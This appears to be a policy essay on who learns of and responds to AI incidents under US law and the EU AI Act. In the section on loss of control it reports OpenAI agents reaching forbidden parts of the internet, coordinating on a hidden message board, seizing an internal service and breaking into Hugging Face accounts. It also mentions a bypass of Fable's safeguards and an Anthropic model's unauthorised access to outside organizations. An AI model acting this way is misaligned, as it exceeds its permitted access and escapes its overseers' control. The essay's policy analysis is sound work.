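A report to California might not have reached the federal government, because the state's emergency office is allowed to forward reports but does not have to. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and companies' trade-secret claims can lead to redactions even in the copies sent to legislators and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, O'Melveny notes, but only for breaking the law's own rules, which OpenAI seems not to have done.

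State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader SB 1047 in 2024. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

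### A test finds help with biological weapons

Suppose a new model, a month before release, can guide an amateur through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. The developer's own testers would probably discover this first, though CAISI might if the developer had agreed to let it test the model. The developer would not have to tell any federal agency. Executive Order 14409 would not help much, because its testing process covers hacking rather than biological risks.

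California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment when they release a model, and to send the state regular summaries of any risk from using their models internally. A company could follow both rules without telling anyone about a dangerous capability on the day it finds it.

Several agencies could claim the lead. CAISI knows how to test models, the Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in weapons, the health department oversees work with dangerous pathogens, and the FBI investigates plots. But each would also have a good reason to decline. CAISI cannot give orders to companies, the health department has no outbreak, and the FBI has no suspect, since discovering that a model is dangerous is not a crime. There might be no agency clearly responsible for the finding, as there was none for the zoo's birds in 1999.

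Commerce has the most usable power to stop the model. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the 2018 export law lets Commerce tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce sends these letters fairly often to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one to restrict an AI model before June 2026.

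### How Commerce stopped Mythos and Fable

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic on June 12, shortly after the company released the two models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use them, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

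The warning came from Amazon. CNN learned that the company had found a way around the extra safeguards on Fable, a version of Mythos for public use (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Amazon sells its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so officials could not easily dismiss its warning as a competitor's complaint.

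The legal basis was weak in places, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence if a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. It had said the opposite about cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

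The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos for certain trusted partners, and on June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to his letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic has therefore committed to reporting that federal law does not require of its competitors.

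It is harder to say who made the decision. Transformer describes a "war of influence" among people close to the president, in which Lutnick seems to have been one of the less important figures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Bessent had wanted tougher security testing in May, but he may also have wanted banks to be able to use Mythos to find their own flaws before criminals did.

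Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When legislators asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

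Kessler's answer implies that CAISI's tests mattered, while Transformer found that they had little influence. Both could be partly right. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, so CAISI may have done more to end the restrictions than to start them. But Kessler had an obvious interest in presenting the decision as technical, and the government has not published the tests.

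Rivalry does not seem to have delayed the response. Commerce acted within days, partly because it did not need anyone's agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether Commerce caught a real danger or raised a false alarm. The episode gave companies more reason to cooperate with voluntary testing. Kessler said they now knew that his bureau had "tools" it could use if they did not cooperate. In late June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, although no law required it to.

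Export controls would do less in the biological example, where the company has not released the model. A letter could keep foreign employees from accessing the model, but American employees could still use it and the developer could keep training it.

### Thieves copy a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If someone steals them, the developer might notice first, or an intelligence agency might find the copy abroad.

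The FBI has the clearest claim to lead here because stealing trade secrets is a crime, and investigating crime is one of its main jobs. CISA would help the company secure its systems, and the intelligence agencies would take a strong interest if a foreign government was responsible. Their aims could conflict. The FBI might want evidence for a trial, the intelligence agencies might want to watch the thief without revealing that they knew about the theft, and CISA might want to warn other AI companies at once. The CIA and the FBI had a similar disagreement over their shared al-Qaeda informant in 2000, so I expect turf rivalry to matter more in this situation than in the other three.

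No federal law specifically requires the developer to report the theft. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and some government contracts have their own reporting rules. A 2022 law will require critical-infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. California law would require a report only if the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. In some circumstances, therefore, a private company would not have to tell anyone that a foreign government had stolen its most dangerous model.

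A court could make an American hosting company delete the stolen copy, but nobody can order a laboratory in another country to stop using it. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that controlled exports of model weights, but Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

### A developer loses control inside its own systems

The Hugging Face attack began as this kind of problem. On May 26 an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching parts of the internet it was not supposed to reach and using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

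On July 5 responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI took the service offline, reported the flaw to its manufacturer on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The next day agents found another way to the internet. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. The warning had stalled inside the company, and rivalry between agencies played no part in that.

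Outsiders may also notice warning signs before the developer does. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that a researcher in Germany later discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on May 13 and apparently probed the site for weaknesses. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, and there was no evidence of a breach that day. The researcher thought catching it in May could have prevented the July attack, which is plausible but easier to say in hindsight.

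If the agents had never left OpenAI's systems, the company would have had no victim to notify, and federal law would not have required it to tell the government. California's rule on deceptive models might apply in a more serious case, where a model tricked its developer to get around controls and this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. In joint advice, CAISI, the NSA and CISA now ask companies to report such incidents voluntarily.

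No agency has a clear duty to take the lead. In a case involving hacking, CAISI could claim responsibility because it studies how models behave, the NSA because of the hacking, and CISA because it defends civilian networks. All three could also leave the matter to the company until the model escaped the company's systems. Only the developer could reliably stop the model at once, so the government would have to persuade it to act or get a court order.

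### The four situations compared

| Situation | Who probably learns first | Whom the developer must tell | Who can order a halt | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company | The victim | Usually no federal agency; California if the harm is severe enough | The developer, or a court | FBI for the investigation and CISA for repairs; none for the model itself |
| A test finds help with biological weapons | The developer or CAISI | No federal agency; California gets periodic risk summaries | The developer; Commerce can restrict foreign access | None. CAISI, Energy, the health department and the FBI could each claim or decline it |
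| Thieves copy a model's weights | The developer or an intelligence agency | Investors if the company is listed and the theft is material; California if severe harm follows | Nobody, once the copy is abroad | FBI, with CISA and the intelligence agencies |
| A developer loses control internally | The developer, sometimes late | No federal agency; California in a few serious cases | The developer, or possibly a court | None. CAISI, the NSA and CISA could each claim or decline it |

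### Exercises and proposals

The government has rehearsed for some AI incidents. In June 2024 CISA's partnership with industry held what it called the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists. A second followed in September, and in January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The playbook is voluntary and covers cybersecurity, so it would help most after a theft or a hack and least with the biological finding.

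RAND, a research institute, has run exercises in which players act as senior US officials during a wave of cyberattacks. They have to respond before they know whether a foreign government, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI is responsible. Officials in July 2026 faced an easier problem, because Hugging Face had contained the attack and OpenAI identified its agents as responsible within about a week.

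Covino and colleagues propose extending the voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409 to models that companies use only internally. They also want standard procedures that specify what developers must report, to whom and by when, and they want federal and state agencies to have more capacity to check those reports. Government checks matter because the outside groups that reviewed the July intrusion had limited access and, according to Mission Local, agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew.

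The Super Intelligence Force's reported charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. The force's report is due in early 2027. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that would require risk management and outside evaluation.

The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026. The committee that will oversee this work should meet by January 31, 2027, iDNES.cz (2026) reported. Under the accord, each company's auditors and safety team report to a committee of its board. An auditor who discovered in January that a model had escaped its controls would therefore tell the company's directors, who could decide whether to call the government and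 which agency to contact.

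## Who acts on a systemic-risk warning under the EU AI Act?

A developer that loses control of a model usually doesn't have to tell any US federal agency. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, a developer that sells a highly capable model in Europe must tell the European Commission if the model causes serious harm. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and have it taken off the European market. The Act specifies who receives almost every kind of warning, but it is much less clear about what the recipient must do next and whom else it must tell.

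### Models and systems

General-purpose AI models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic train, can do many tasks. An AI system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a program that recommends drug doses. Under the Act, the company that develops and markets either one is its provider, and an organization that uses a system is its deployer.

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models. The Commission uses this power through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

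National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, oversee most AI systems. The AI Office could already monitor a system if the same company had developed the underlying model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the first formal amendments to the Act, expanded that role. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office alone has enforced the Act for such systems, including those where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

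National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company made both the system and its underlying model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that helps run critical infrastructure, systems for the courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The Commission's original proposal excepted only the regulated products. The stated reason for the exceptions is that these sectors already have specialised supervisors, which is plausible for hospitals and banks, though governments may have wanted to protect their own agencies.

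Three other bodies have smaller roles:

- The AI Board brings together one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and cannot give orders to companies.
- The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, and can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the market surveillance authority for AI that EU institutions use, so it would handle a faulty system in the Commission's own medical service.

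Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities. Denmark met the deadline, and Italy chose its digital and cybersecurity agencies that September. Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies, so someone raising a warning there may have to find the right one before anyone considers taking it to Brussels. Many other states were late. In July 2026 the Omnibus still cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as medicine or hiring.

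The AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on research funding or industrial policy. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office's new work but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

### Ways to raise a warning

| Route | Who gives the warning | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report on a model (Article 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | No stated deadline for acting |
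| Incident report on a high-risk system (Article 73) | Provider of the system | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Take appropriate measures within seven days |
| Complaint (Article 89) | A company that builds on the model | AI Office | No stated duty to reply |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | AI Office | Inform the Board before using its powers |
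| Request to investigate a system (Article 75) | National authority | AI Office | Say within four months whether it will act, or why not |
| Request for information about a model (Article 75) | National authority | AI Office | Supply what it considers relevant within 30 days |
| Request to use powers over a model (Article 88) | National authority | Commission | No stated deadline |

The Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

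A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 makes the deadlines more precise. The first report is due within two days if the model disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and 15 days for most other harm. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, which the Act's definition does not mention. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

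Signatories must also send the AI Office a safety report on a new model by the time they release it. If testers found that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the AI Office should therefore hear about it, though perhaps only on the day of release.

According to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the attack on Hugging Face, an American platform, although California did not require a report.

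The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that notices a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports partly as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns.

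This route has little practical use yet because the Omnibus delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is also narrow, because providers of many kinds of high-risk systems have to report only fundamental-rights incidents under Article 73 if another EU law already requires an equivalent report. This saves companies paperwork, but the AI authority may have to learn of a death from another agency.

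A company that builds on somebody else's model may notice a problem first, for example when an update makes its product behave strangely. Article 89 lets it complain to the AI Office, but it has to explain which rule the model's provider has broken, and it may know little about how the provider trained or tested the model. It may also be reluctant to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace.

The scientific panel does not depend on a supplier in this way, but it needs agreement among its own members. Springlex's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that at least a simple majority must support an alert, or 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The experts must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel "may" send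 the alert and the Commission "may" then use its powers. An alert does not suspend the model while the AI Office decides.

The AI Office has longer to respond to an incident when a national authority raises it than when the provider reports it. Suppose a chatbot that the AI Office supervises counts as high-risk and seriously injures somebody. If the provider reports the incident, the AI Office has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the provider doesn't report it and a national authority raises the matter, the AI Office has up to four months just to say whether it will act. The authority must also give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting an infringement, which may be difficult without the provider's records.

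### What the Commission can do

When the warning concerns a model, the Commission can start with an informal dialogue or use Article 91 to demand documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It may hire independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

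Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop its developer from training it or selling it elsewhere. Even so, the Commission has clearer power to stop public access to a dangerous model than any US agency does.

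The Omnibus gave the AI Office some stronger powers over the systems it exclusively supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of refusal, or about €2.7 million a day in the same example. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these powers apply to systems, not directly to models. But a developer's chatbot and the model behind it come from the same company, and the AI Office may use what it finds for other purposes under the Act. Inspecting the chatbot could therefore provide evidence about the model, at least if the records are in Europe.

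The AI Office must notify the national authority for the market concerned before it bans or recalls a system, but it does not need that authority's permission.

### A failure at a hospital

Suppose it is late 2028, when the postponed rules will apply. A European hospital uses a program that recommends drug doses. The program counts as a medical device, and a small company built it on an American developer's general-purpose model with systemic risk. After the developer updates the model, the program recommends ten times the correct dose of a heart drug, and a patient dies.

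While investigating, the hospital discovers that the updated model also sent the hospital's database an unusual command and exposed a flaw in the database software. An attacker has already used the flaw to copy patient files.

| Who receives a report | Who sends it | Latest first report | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The model's developer | 10 days | AI Act, Article 55, with the deadline from the code |
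| National medical-device authority | The dose program's maker | 10 days | Medical Device Regulation |
| National market surveillance authority for the device | The hospital, after telling the program's maker | Immediately | AI Act, Article 26 |
| National authority chosen for these reports | The dose program's maker, if the incident also broke fundamental-rights law | 15 days | AI Act, Article 73 |
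| National computer security response team or cybersecurity authority | The hospital | 24 hours | NIS2 Directive |
| National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The database software's maker | 24 hours | Cyber Resilience Act |
| National data protection authority | The hospital | 72 hours | General Data Protection Regulation |

Some of these bodies may be the same. For example, a country's medical-device authority normally also enforces the AI Act for medical devices. Other bodies may become involved later. The market surveillance authority must tell the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if it receives a report of an incident involving those rights. The response team must inform ENISA and other affected countries where appropriate, particularly if the attack affects more than one country.

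The database's maker would not have had to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act if nobody had yet exploited it. The response team can also delay passing on a report if spreading the details would create a security risk.

The first gap in information sharing comes after the developer tells the AI Office about the faulty update. The AI Office must promptly send a national authority the relevant information when a report concerns a high-risk system that the Office supervises. The Act contains no equivalent duty for reports about models. Under the Act, the developer should inform national authorities "as appropriate", so it might think that telling the AI Office was enough. EU bodies and governments have a general duty to cooperate sincerely, but that duty doesn't specify which reports officials must forward or by when.

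The device authority can ask the AI Office for help only if it needs information about the model to finish its investigation and has made all appropriate efforts to get it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. By then, other hospitals may have used the program for weeks. The authority can restrict the dose program on its own, but it cannot order the developer to fix the model.

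National authorities, in turn, must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. It is arguable whether this duty covers a death that the program's maker had to report only under medical-device law. The cybersecurity bodies have no specific duty to tell the AI Office about the database flaw, so the AI Office might investigate the wrong dose without learning that the same update had helped an attacker.

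These gaps can arise without anyone protecting turf. Staff at all the bodies could follow the law, get on well and still not realise they were looking at the same update.

If the failure had happened in late 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would not yet have applied to the hospital or the dose program's maker. The developer would still have had to tell the AI Office, and duties under medical-device, cybersecurity and data protection law would also have applied.

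### The first requests to developers

The AI Office used its new powers over models within four weeks of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and describes two sets. In one, the Office asked leading developers about safety, security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A request does not mean a company has broken the law.

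According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about how serious they were. For AI systems, the Act allows a company to ignore a "simple request", but if it replies, its answers must not be misleading. For models, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information.

The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had found the documents they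 volunteered insufficient. The questions concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organizations.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. This is probably partly because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. However, the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an attack on another company's computers seems to meet that description even if nobody planned it. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A court may eventually have to decide, and its answer matters because a dangerous model is likely to show what it can do in testing first.

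This is a disagreement about the extent of the Commission's power. It does not show a European agency and a national authority fighting over the same case.

### Who gets to see the models?

In May 2026, before the Commission could demand access, OpenAI offered to let it use GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with advanced hacking skills. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, but these had not covered access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. By then, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

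The Commission had not decided which of its people would use OpenAI's model. In The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a spokesman mentioned ENISA, DG Connect and the AI Office, which is part of DG Connect. There is no public evidence that these bodies argued over the model, though they could easily have done so. The Commission might not have worked out who had the right staff and a secure place to run the tests.

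A more serious obstacle appeared in June, when the US order against Mythos and Fable cut off European users too. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). In July, the Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity. According to Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026), the plan consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiating access to American models.

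The power to evaluate models has strengthened the Commission's position since then, but it might not solve this problem. European officials would count as foreign users under an order like the one in June. If the US government refused a licence, a developer could risk an EU fine for denying those officials access and a US penalty for granting it.

### Brussels or national authorities?

The case for central supervision is strongest for models. A single model may be part of thousands of products across the EU, and a national authority might see only one or two of the failures the model causes. The AI Office can combine reports from several countries and deal with the developer once. It would also be wasteful for 27 governments to compete for the few people who can test a frontier model. The Commission argued for the Omnibus by saying that more central oversight would reduce fragmentation for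 developers, which benefits companies but does not by itself make anyone safer.

Central supervision also prevents a developer from choosing a lenient country, but it makes everyone depend on one office. Under exclusive supervision, a national authority that sees a dangerous chatbot can't use the AI Act to stop it. The authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer but can decline. The authority could still use its powers under other laws, such as those on data protection.

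The Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where the leading developers are based. It might therefore hesitate to restrict an American model during a trade dispute, or be too eager to do so. National authorities answer to politicians too, but 27 governments are less likely to hesitate for the same reason at the same time.

National supervision makes more sense for systems like the hospital's. A medical-device authority already inspects manufacturers and understands how hospitals use their products, while the AI Office would have to learn this or ask. The present division is therefore broadly reasonable, but it works only if national staff report what they see to the AI Office. Busuioc's comparison of Europol and Frontex suggests that they will do so more readily if they get useful help in return.

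National authorities would probably benefit most from early news of faults in models. Requiring the AI Office to forward model incident reports promptly, as it already must for the high-risk systems it supervises, would give them that without changing who is in charge. In the hospital example, other countries' authorities could then have warned their hospitals about the update before working out what to ask for.
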